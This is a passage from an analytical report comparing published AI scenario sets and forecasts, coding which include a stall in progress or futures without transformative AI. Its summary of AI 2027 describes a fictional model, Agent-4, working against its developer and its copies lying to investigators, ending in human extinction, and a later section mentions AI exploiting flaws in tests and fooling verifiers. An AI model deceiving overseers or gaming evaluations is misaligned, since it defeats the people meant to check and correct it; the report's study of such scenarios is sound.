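FRI first reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. In the corrected wording, which the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert expects 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. These figures are partly forecasts about colleagues, since an expert who felt certain of moderate progress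 might still expect a quarter of the panel to see it as slow.

Neither the 28% for slow progress nor the appliedAI Institute's 5% for a plateau can serve as an estimate of the chance that AI stalls. Panellists chose the "best match" among three descriptions, so they would have to pick slow progress even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The 28% therefore covers both a stall and a slowdown. The institute's three projections, by contrast, have no clear place for a slowdown.

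The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, if progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, forecasters expect the risk to be roughly five times as high. That multiple is relative to the slow scenario, and it might well be larger relative to a world where AI had stopped improving.

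The original question asked only about the state of AI in 2030. By June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was asking when rapid progress would arrive, so panellists could give dates after 2030. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports this survey wave, in which the panel also forecast when AGI would arrive and which factors would enable or block it by 2040.

| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon year | Branches present | Transformative AI by the horizon | Stated cause of any stall |
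|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (modelled in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which adds a bout of automation) | International Monetary Fund | December 2023 (model paper March 2024) | None stated; about 2043 in the longest AGI scenario | Tentative: slowdown (business as usual), continuation (AGI in 20 years), acceleration (AGI in five years); no stall | Broad threshold: both AGI scenarios, probably the bout of automation; none in business as usual. Strict threshold: unclear in the AGI scenarios, where AI matches people at every task but need not outperform experts | No stall |
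| *Four futures of generative AI in the enterprise* | Deloitte | Undated; latest source September 2024 | 2027 | Tentative: slowdown (The Bubble Bursts, close to a stall), continuation (the other three); no stall, no acceleration | Broad threshold: unclear in Growth with Costs, none in the others. Strict threshold: none | No stall; slowdown from persistent errors and disappointing returns |
| Slow, moderate and rapid progress (LEAP survey) | Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | 2030 | Slowdown (slow), tentative continuation (moderate), acceleration (rapid); no stall | Broad threshold: rapid; unclear in moderate; none in slow, though one critic disagrees. Strict threshold: probably rapid | No stall |
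| *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* | World Economic Forum | January 2026 | 2030 | Slowdown (Co-Pilot Economy, Stalled Progress), acceleration (Supercharged Progress, The Age of Displacement); no stall, no continuation | Broad threshold: probably both acceleration scenarios. Strict threshold: none | No stall; slowdown after a fall in AI share prices, with costly computing and the limits of existing models |

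## AI 2027 and other safety researchers' scenarios since 2023

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings. In the darker one, AI becomes much better than the best human at every cognitive task in December 2027. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who also wrote "What 2026 looks like". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance.

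Other researchers who write about AI safety have been vaguer about dates, and a few of their scenarios allow for advanced AI never arriving.

### From assistant to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research, so that each model helps staff build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

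| Date | Model | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly; fails at simple tasks that take a long time | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as top experts; chooses research topics less well than most OpenBrain scientists | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does any coding task as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply | 4 |
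| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that bottlenecks limit how much AI programmers speed up research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and additional programming labour has diminishing returns.

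*AI 2027* also describes a late plateau. Suppose the cost of training a model of given ability has halved every year, and AI then makes research progress 100 times faster. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, perhaps five to ten times in all, before research ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. If human researchers would have reached those limits in five years, AI would reach them in about 18 days. Most scenarios in other sets in which progress stalls assume the same kind of limit. They differ from *AI 2027* in whether the limit lies below or above human ability, which is also the question behind Takahashi's upper-bound scenario.

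*AI 2027* bases its date for the superhuman coder partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. It projects that if the doublings kept getting shorter, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. Getting from the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026 to even one working year, about 2,000 hours, by that date would take 7.4 doublings, or one every 1.8 months. The recent pace was about one every three months, and METR's 12-hour figure required only 50% reliability. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are highly uncertain what task length a superhuman coder would need, so a shortfall on this measure would not by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

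### Two endings, one timeline

Both endings of AI 2027 share every event up to October 2027. By then OpenBrain's safety team has evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower leaks it to the press. The government sets up a committee of officials and executives to oversee OpenBrain. With a Chinese company only two months behind, the committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

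In the race ending it does. Superintelligence follows in December 2027 and eventually wipes out humanity.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Engineers cut the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, and outside researchers question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning is in English that people can read.

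In the "slowdown" in *AI 2027*, Safer-1 speeds up algorithmic progress 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but this is still twice the rate of June 2027. The president forces five rival American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Safer-3 is better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task by February 2028, and Safer-4 is superintelligent in April. The vote therefore delays superintelligence by four months. By 2030 the world has fusion power, cures for many diseases and a basic income, and a tiny group of people controls the AI.

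Both endings of AI 2027 are acceleration branches that pass the strict threshold by early 2028. Neither depicts a stall or a future without transformative AI. An official who prepared for both would still have no plan for a 2030 in which AI is good only at office work.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, calls the scenario's race ending the only realistic path and says the gentler slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". The commentary doubts that people could keep control of superintelligence, but it more or less accepts the scenario's date for its arrival.

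### Why they wrote one path

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done with his 2021 scenario, then discarded that draft and wrote it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They did not aim for a particular ending. After finishing the race ending, they wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises and found it harder to write.

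AI 2027 gives several reasons for including so much detail. Claims about the future are often too vague to check, but a dated scenario can later be compared with what happened. Working through the whole sequence also raised new questions. AI 2027 compares the exercise to the US military's simulations of a war over Taiwan, and it offers thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

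Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be true, as Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, acknowledged in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). For example, a story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of getting all ten right. The team therefore aimed for the most plausible story it could write at its chosen level of detail.

In the notes to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story shows roughly their modal arrival date for AGI, and that their median was somewhat later. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. The two can differ when a forecast has a long tail. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and less in each later year. The mode is then 2027 but the median is 2030,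 and there is a 75% chance that AGI arrives after 2027 or never. Any forecast of that shape puts most of its probability on futures that the story leaves out.

The team's forecasts continued to move later. When the team began writing AI 2027, the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median. By publication, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 the team added that updates to its model had made the model's median a year and a half later, but that 2027 remained a serious possibility. In November, apparently because many readers had taken the story's date for the team's forecast, it added a note at the top of the page "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that it did not know exactly when anyone would build AGI.

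AI 2027 depicts AI going from mostly able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything during 2027, with the caveat that this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. At the slower pace, the rise would last until the end of 2031. That would be a very different world for a finance ministry, and a third branch depicting it might have been useful.

There is still a case for planning with the fast version. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging rather than argue over exact probabilities. They expect plans for hard cases to work fairly well in easier ones. I doubt this holds if AI progress stalls, because the main danger then is having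 spent too much on preparations.

### How the pace has held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with events. They found that progress on the quantitative measures was very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman coder would become about 35, which would put the coder in early 2028 and superintelligence around spring 2029. This estimate is crude because it ignores that slower AI progress would also mean less help from AI with AI research.

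AI 2027's notes forecast a score of 80% in early 2026 on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The best score that the appliedAI Institute reported in August 2026 was 73%, up from the 38% that the notes give for OpenAI's agent Operator but still below the forecast.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote up much of the story, judges it more kindly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he credits the team with predicting the rapid takeover of coding agents in early 2026. Like the February graders, he has a stake in the verdict, although a benchmark score leaves less room for leniency than a description does. As with the 2021 story, the grades cover only the years before AI takes over much of its own development. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast those years mostly by extending straight lines on graphs, and they considered that part better grounded than what follows.

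### A slower future, also on its own

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) in the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world profoundly, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between researchers inventing AI methods, companies turning those methods into products, and people and organisations adopting the products. They argue that invention can be very quick, but that the other two processes depend on habits, laws, training and proof that a system is safe enough to use, especially in fields such as medicine. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way their staff worked. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic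 effects of AI to take decades, and expect human work to consist increasingly of directing and checking AI.

They depict one main future, much as Kokotajlo and colleagues do, but their policy advice allows for error by favouring measures that help society withstand many kinds of shock. Their future is a slow adoption branch that does not specify how capable the best AI will be in any given year, so the speed of capability progress is unclear, as is whether the scenario meets the broad threshold. It probably does not meet the strict threshold, because they doubt that AI could ever greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting political events.

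Both works' timelines fall within the range of opinion among AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds almost the same but suggests actual use, was 2116. The 69-year gap seems to be partly due to wording, but it also suggests that many respondents expect deployment to lag far behind ability.

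A reader could use the two works together to plan for a fast and a slow future. However, no single author published them as a set, and neither includes a scenario in which AI progress stalls.

### A delay by treaty

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project returned to slower progress with *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, published on 9 July 2026. It again follows one detailed path, but it depicts what they want to happen, not what they expect. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action, more than two years later than in *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

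Axios' *First look* (2026) describes how the two governments make a "verified slowdown" part of an international deal, and how several companies in several countries scale up slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. The companies disclose almost everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that outsiders can check their safety claims. The extra years give governments time to deal with job losses, the concentration of power, and the risk of losing control of AI.

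The authors give the plan a 5 to 20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a long interview with Kokotajlo about it. They also describe a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI already outperforms top experts. By the definitions used here, the plan is a slowdown because progress is far slower than its authors expect without a treaty. AI still passes both thresholds before 2040. The pause holds AI well above the strict threshold, though it may look like a plateau to people living through it.

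A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan assumes that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted the safety researchers' view of a race to superintelligence, and that it leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. The second objection is a fair criticism of a single path. A takeover could lead to a slowdown or to a faster race, and a scenario set could have shown both.

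### Sets in which advanced AI may not come

In April 2023, two years before *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published "Five Worlds of AI" on their blogs. They borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in how hard certain mathematical problems are. Aaronson and Barak sort possible futures with three questions, the first of which is whether AI fizzles.

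In the AI-Fizzle scenario, progress in AI soon stalls. AI still matters, but it disappoints, much as nuclear power did after the high hopes of the 1950s. One suggested cause is that the cost of data and computing may rise so steeply with performance that people remain cheaper and more reliable for most jobs. Another is that politics might stop AI, as it arguably stopped nuclear power.

If AI does not fizzle and civilisation continues in recognisable form, the result is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. The technology is roughly the same in both: AI does many experts' tasks at a fraction of the cost but remains a tool. In Futurama this makes most people better off, while in AI-Dystopia it enables surveillance, worsens inequality and benefits the powerful. If civilisation does not continue in recognisable form, AI has learned to improve itself without human data or hardware, and the result is either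 Singularia, a kind of paradise, or Paperclipalypse, in which AI destroys humanity.

AI-Fizzle is a no-transformative-AI branch. It may also be a stall, but "fairly soon" leaves room for some improvement after 2023, and there is no horizon year to show how much. The stated cause is a cost that no one would pay, which is also one of the two causes Takahashi gave for his upper bound. Futurama and AI-Dystopia probably pass the broad threshold, and the last two worlds pass the strict one. The five short sketches, written by two people for a blog post, cover a wider range of outcomes than *AI 2027*, which drew on tabletop exercises and 100 advisers, but in far less depth.

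In 2024 Convergence Analysis published a paper on how to build scenarios for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over the future. Its only grid, included as an illustration, combines Korinek's three arrival dates with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. In three of them, AI progress is business as usual.

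The grid shows why planners should look at variables together. AGI in 20 years may seem better than AGI in five because it leaves more time to prepare, but if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, the benefits may be worth having sooner. Hua and Belfield's earlier study of European competition law had five variables with 486 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6), but it examined the variables one at a time, so it could not detect such interactions. The grid's three business-as-usual cells may hardly differ, because the difficulty of controlling AGI matters little in a world without it. Another variable, such as how widely people misuse ordinary AI, would make that column more useful.

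Convergence Analysis also recommends working out "theories of victory", which describe how humanity might avoid catastrophe, alongside accounts of how catastrophe might happen. Plan A is one such theory. A good theory of victory should keep lowering the risk, because a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a ten-year delay and about 63% over a century. A plateau or treaty that only holds AI where it is would therefore not be safe indefinitely if that AI were dangerous. But a holding strategy that is easier to achieve may allow time to develop a better one.

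In October 2024 the organisation ran Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston, with Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. About 30 economists, forecasters and AI policy specialists considered what three scenarios for 2030, each with a different level of AI capability, would mean for work and growth. The set is not conditional, because capability varies between the scenarios. This report does not code the scenarios individually.

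| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon year | Branches present | Transformative AI by the horizon | Stated cause of any stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Five Worlds of AI" | Aaronson and Barak, on their blogs | April 2023 | None | Tentative: stall (AI-Fizzle, possibly a slowdown), continuation (Futurama, AI-Dystopia), acceleration (Singularia, Paperclipalypse) | Broad threshold: probably Futurama and AI-Dystopia, clearly Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Strict threshold: the last two. None in AI-Fizzle | Costs that rise too steeply with performance; possibly politics |
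| Nine-cell grid (illustration of a method, not counted as a set) | Convergence Analysis | 2024 | None; AGI in about 20 years at the latest | Korinek's three: tentative slowdown, continuation, acceleration | Broad threshold: six of nine cells. Strict threshold: unclear | No stall |
| Threshold 2030 | Convergence Analysis, with Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute | October 2024 | 2030 | Uncoded | Uncoded | Uncoded |
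| *AI 2027* (single-path scenario, two endings) | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | About 2030 | Acceleration (both endings) | Both thresholds: both endings | No stall |
| *AI as Normal Technology* (single-path scenario) | Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | None; covers decades | Speed of capability unclear; slow adoption | Broad threshold: unclear. Strict threshold: probably not met | No stall |
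| *AI 2040* (single-path scenario, a recommendation) | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | 2040 | Slowdown, with a pause in the mid-2030s | Both thresholds | No stall; the pause is deliberate and comes after the strict threshold |

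## How many sets leave out a stall or a future without transformative AI

Most publishers have included at least one future without transformative AI, but far fewer have included a stall. Aaronson and Barak's "Five Worlds of AI", for example, includes a world in which AI fizzles, whereas *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both depict AI surpassing human experts.

The next table gathers the codes from the case sections. It lists all 23 works with coded scenarios, more than the ten mentioned at the outset. It omits RAND's scenarios on general AI and the Threshold 2030 set because their scenarios are not coded individually here. "Yes" means that at least one scenario in the work fits the column.

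| Work | Type | Horizon year | Stall branch | Future short of the broad threshold | Future short of the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2040* (National Intelligence Council) | Government | 2040 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *AI 2030 Scenarios* (Government Office for Science) | Government | 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science) | Government | 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
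| *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (OECD) | Government | 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Four Futures of Work* (RSA) | Think tank | 2035 | Tentative yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Work/Technology 2050* (The Millennium Project) | Think tank | 2050 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Advanced AI* (Centre for Future Generations) | Think tank | 2028 to 2032 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Preparing for the Age of AI* (appliedAI Institute) | Think tank | 2029 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
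| *AI National Security Scenarios* (CIGI) | Think tank | 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Workforce of the future* (PwC) | Business | 2030 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| *Eight Futures of Work* (World Economic Forum) | Business | 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Four futures of generative AI in the enterprise* (Deloitte) | Business | 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (World Economic Forum) | Business | 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
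| *Life 3.0* (Tegmark) | Research | None | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi) | Research | None | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek) | Research | About 2043 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Five Worlds of AI" (Aaronson and Barak) | Research | None | Tentative yes | Yes | Yes |
| LEAP survey scenarios (Forecasting Research Institute) | Research | 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
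| *Worldbuilding competition* (Future of Life Institute) | Conditional set | 2045 | No | No | Unclear |
| *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo) | Single path | 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project) | Single path | About 2030 | No | No | No |
| *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Single path | None | No | Unclear | Probably |
| *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project) | Single path | 2040 | No | No | No |

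### The omission rates

Thirteen of the 23 works have no stall branch. In three works (the Future of Life Institute's contest, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*), AI reaches the broad threshold in every future. Only *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* also have AI reach the strict threshold in every future.

These figures mix works with different purposes. Excluding the contest, which is a conditional set, and the four single-path works leaves 18 ordinary sets. Eight of the 18 omit a stall, and none clearly omits a future short of either threshold. The table below also splits the 18 by type of publisher. Numbers in brackets are counts of works too vague to code.

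| Works counted | No stall branch | No future short of the broad threshold | No future short of the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 works | 13 (5 unclear) | 3 (4 unclear) | 2 (3 unclear) |
| 18 ordinary sets | 8 (5 unclear) | 0 (3 unclear) | 0 (2 unclear) |
| 4 from governments and international bodies | 2 (1 unclear) | 0 (1 unclear) | 0 (1 unclear) |
| 5 from think tanks, charities and foresight networks | 1 (1 unclear) | 0 (1 unclear) | 0 (1 unclear) |
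| 4 from consultancies and business bodies | 3 (1 unclear) | 0 (1 unclear) | 0 |
| 5 from economists, AI researchers and forecasters | 2 (2 unclear) | 0 | 0 |

The count of eight sets out of 18 that omit a stall is uncertain. It falls to six if two borderline cases, AI Disappoints and Deloitte's Bubble Bursts, count as stalls. It rises to 15 if the two tentative stalls are really slowdowns and all five unclear sets lack a stall. It is therefore unclear whether most sets omit a stall. The publisher groups are too small to rank confidently, and some assignments are debatable. For example, Korinek's set appeared in an IMF magazine, and moving it to the group of governments and international bodies would give that group three omissions out of five.

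Publishers include a future without transformative AI much more often than a stall. Even if AI Disappoints and The Bubble Bursts count as stalls, six sets have such a future but no stall: both World Economic Forum sets, the British set of 2026, the Centre for Future Generations' set, Korinek's and the LEAP survey scenarios. These six come from all four types of publisher. Every stall in these sets is also a future without transformative AI, so sets with a stall could not outnumber sets with such a future.

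Three of the four business sets also have no scenario in which AI passes the strict threshold, and PwC's probably has none. A company that relied only on these sets would have plans for AI that improves slowly or quickly, but probably none for AI that stops improving or outperforms experts at nearly everything.

In RAND's review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues describe a different range. They write that scenarios typically distinguish a slow takeoff, in which progress is continuous and visible, from a fast one, in which AI improves too abruptly for outsiders to follow. Both lead to AI far beyond human ability, so the distinction does not cover whether AI gets there. This distinction fits *AI 2027*, one of the review's two recent examples, much better than it fits the 18 ordinary sets. Sarma and colleagues do not claim that the review is systematic, and they give no count of scenarios.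 They draw mostly on blogs, forums and research organisations that discuss general AI, where writers have usually accepted that it is coming.

### What an omission can show

The contest's organisers excluded late arrival on purpose, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the one path they found most plausible. Neither omission means they thought the missing future was impossible.

Nine of the 18 ordinary sets look only three to seven years ahead, which makes a future without transformative AI easy to include. All nine include one, but that is weak evidence that their authors take a lasting failure seriously. Takahashi's upper bound is the only scenario in the 18 sets that clearly shows people trying to build human-level AI and never succeeding, although AI-Fizzle, which has no end date, could be read that way.

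The opposite holds for a stall, where an omission means more if the set covers a shorter period. Few people would expect AI to stand still for thirty years, so leaving a stall out of a set that ends in 2050 implies little. For a set written in 2026, a stall to 2030 is only a four-year pause, and leaving it out implies a stronger claim about the pace of progress. The British set of 2026 is the clearest example, because its lowest capability score assumes substantial improvement.

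The 18 sets are not all independent judgements, because two publishers supplied two sets each, and Hobbs worked on the OECD paper and advised on two other sets. If only the later set from each of those two publishers counts, six of the remaining 16 omit a stall.

### Why progress stops when it does

Five sets have a stall branch, and together they give few causes for the stall. The table sorts these causes and adds, for comparison, the causes of slowdowns and of halts that come later in a scenario.

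| Cause | Stall branches | Slowdowns and later halts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | OECD, appliedAI Institute | Slow Burn, Takahashi's upper bound |
| Scarce or costly computing power and data | OECD, AI-Fizzle | AI Disappoints, Slow Burn, A Bright Winter |
| Lost investment | RSA, OECD | A Bright Winter, the World Economic Forum's two slow scenarios |
| Deliberate decision | OECD and AI-Fizzle, as a possibility | 1984, Takahashi's multipolar scenario, *AI 2040* |
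| War, accident or catastrophe | CIGI, in its summary only | Open Frontier |

Technical limits, scarce inputs and lost investment each appear in two of the five. Deliberate decisions also appear in two, but only as possibilities mentioned in passing. No set develops a future in which governments or the public stop AI at roughly its present level. When people do stop it on purpose, they usually do so after AI has overtaken experts, as in *AI 2040* and Takahashi's multipolar scenario, or under a surveillance state, as in Tegmark's 1984.

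This gap is strange because the route to such a decision is easy to describe. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *From AGI to ASI* that a large accident, or even a credible near miss, could change public opinion, liability law and regulation enough to make further scaling politically or commercially impossible, though still technically feasible. Competition between states and companies pushes the other way, and they doubt that countries could coordinate a worldwide limit. A scenario set could explore which pressure would be stronger.

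Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks, and two of them barely appear in the scenario sets. One is evaluation. Developers need tests that show whether a change has improved a system, but AI quickly exhausts tests and learns to exploit their flaws, and once it surpasses human level, nobody can check its answers against a person's. Of the 18 sets, only the Centre for Future Generations' comes close to depicting this problem, with verifiers that models learn to fool.

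The other is what they call the abstraction barrier. AI trained on human writing may recombine human concepts brilliantly but be unable to form new ones. They think a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but containing only science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. With such a barrier, AI would reach roughly the level of the people it learned from and stop there. The closest published scenarios are Futurama and AI-Dystopia, in which AI does many experts' tasks but remains a tool.

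### The case for leaving a stall out

The usual argument is that a stall would change less than it seems, because companies would keep integrating the AI they already have. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given job falls at least fourfold a year, because hardware improvements give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms cut the computing needed about threefold. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and think some degree of it is highly plausible even if the best models stop improving.

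By this argument, a stalled world is worth describing because it would keep changing, but the argument assumes that only ability stalls. Most of the saving comes from better algorithms, and whatever stopped research from producing more capable models might also stop it from producing cheaper ones. With hardware improvements alone, the $1 billion job would still cost about $17 million after ten years. Genewein and colleagues add that developers may use much of the new computing power for research rather than for serving users, which would also slow the fall in prices.

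A second objection to stall scenarios is that too many things would have to fail at once. Computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 11-fold a year, the product of improving hardware (1.5-fold), rising investment (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (threefold). Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten. If investment stopped rising, the other two would still give 4.5-fold growth a year. Over five years that is a gain of about 1,800-fold instead of 180,000-fold, a severe slowdown but not a stall.

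That calculation treats the three sources as independent, but they probably aren't. Investors pay for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some of the evidence Hobbs and colleagues cite suggests that the most valuable methods work only at large scale. Ability also may not rise in proportion to computing power. If each step requires ten times as much computing power as the last, 4.5-fold annual growth produces a step about every 18 months, which a planner might find hard to tell from a plateau.

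AI might also prevent a stall by doing AI research itself. Research tends to get harder as a field matures, and keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if AI could do the research, tenfold annual growth in effective computing power would supply 18 times as many artificial researchers in a little over a year, at the same cost. They concede that the calculation covers only the thinking part of research, and that artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments. They add that the argument holds only if progress doesn't stop before AI becomes a useful research assistant, so it is stronger against a stall late in the decade than against one that begins now.

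Genewein and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human level. Even if no single system became more capable than a typical person, its owner could run millions of copies at high speed, and together they might solve problems that no individual could. Progress would then end where computing power ran short or returns diminished, and there is no particular reason for that to happen at human level. The argument is weaker below human level, because a million copies of a system that cannot plan a long project may still be unable to plan one. Scenario writers who want a plateau therefore have better reason to place it below the broad threshold than exactly on it, where many discussions of "human-level AI" seem to put it.

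### The case for keeping one in

Sarma and colleagues assume that investment, scaling and improvement will continue at varying rates, but admit that this is uncertain. AI has been through "winters" before, when research progress ebbed. They consider the conditions for another plausible, naming a technical plateau, computing bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation, but do not develop the stagnation scenario. Bengio and colleagues also call it plausible that progress to 2030 "could slow or plateau", for example because data or energy runs short. Their executive summary puts slowing and plateauing in one phrase, though the full text separates them, so an official who read only the summary might assume that planning for a slowdown was enough.

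A slow scenario often isn't a stall. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, so a government that prepared for that scenario would have prepared for a large change in at least one profession.

Plausibility alone is a weak reason to include a stall, and forecasters who expected slower AI progress have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment run by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI specialists and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks such as a set of mathematics problems. The superforecasters' estimates were still too low in the second year. This is a fair reason to give a stall a small probability. It is a weaker reason to give it none, because the experiment tested forecasters on a trend that continued, and extending a trend cannot show when it will break. Sarma and colleagues list this among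 the main weaknesses of trend extrapolation.

The better reason to keep a stall scenario is that a stall calls for different decisions. Sarma and colleagues write that in a long stagnation, questions about when general AI will arrive would become less pressing, and analysts would turn to innovation policy and the wider research system. Preparing only for rapid progress also has drawbacks. Rules written too early can burden small companies more than large ones and discourage open-source development, and money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. These losses are spread out and hard to measure, so officials may give them too little weight compared with a vivid catastrophe.

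Sarma and colleagues argue that technical staff, independent testing of AI systems and ways of tracking progress are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a different route, so a government that invests in them loses little if progress stalls. That holds for those investments, but not for a hospital budget that depends on better diagnostic software by 2029, or a loan for data centres whose owner expects each generation of models to earn more than the last. A stall would hurt the people who made those commitments, and they would need a scenario that states its cause. Robot investment recovered within a few years of the 2008 crash, so a lender facing a stall caused by lost funding might reasonably wait, but a lender facing a technical limit might never get its money back.

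## How the choice of branches changed after 2022

Before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, scenario writers usually looked more than a decade ahead and seldom made clear how capable AI would be. Since then, they have usually looked about four years ahead and varied the speed of AI progress between scenarios. It is harder to tell whether they have become more willing to depict a stall in progress, because most of the earlier sets are too vague to show whether they include one.

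### Seven sets before ChatGPT, eleven after

Seven of the 18 ordinary sets came out before ChatGPT and eleven after. The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute's contest and the single-path works. It counts the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings as separate scenarios because they reach different thresholds. For Korinek, it includes only the three scenarios in his IMF article.

| | 7 sets before ChatGPT | 11 sets after ChatGPT |
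|---|---|---|
| Median distance from publication to horizon year | 16 years (5 dated sets) | 4 years (10 dated sets) |
| AI capability is a variable | 2 clearly, 2 partly | 10 |
| Stall branch | 1, tentatively (5 unclear) | 4, one of them tentatively |
| Acceleration branch | 3, all tentatively (4 unclear) | 10, two of them tentatively |
| Scenarios that pass the broad threshold | 12 of 40 (20 unclear) | 25 of 51 (7 unclear) |
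| Scenarios that pass the strict threshold | 10 of 40 (11 unclear) | 11 of 51 (5 unclear) |

The best-supported change is that the scenarios' horizons became shorter. The five earlier sets with an end date look 12 to 31 years ahead. Of the ten later ones, all but Korinek's look three to seven years ahead. Much of the change comes from writers keeping the same end year as time passed. Eight of the 15 dated sets end in 2030, from PwC's in 2017 to the British one of June 2026.

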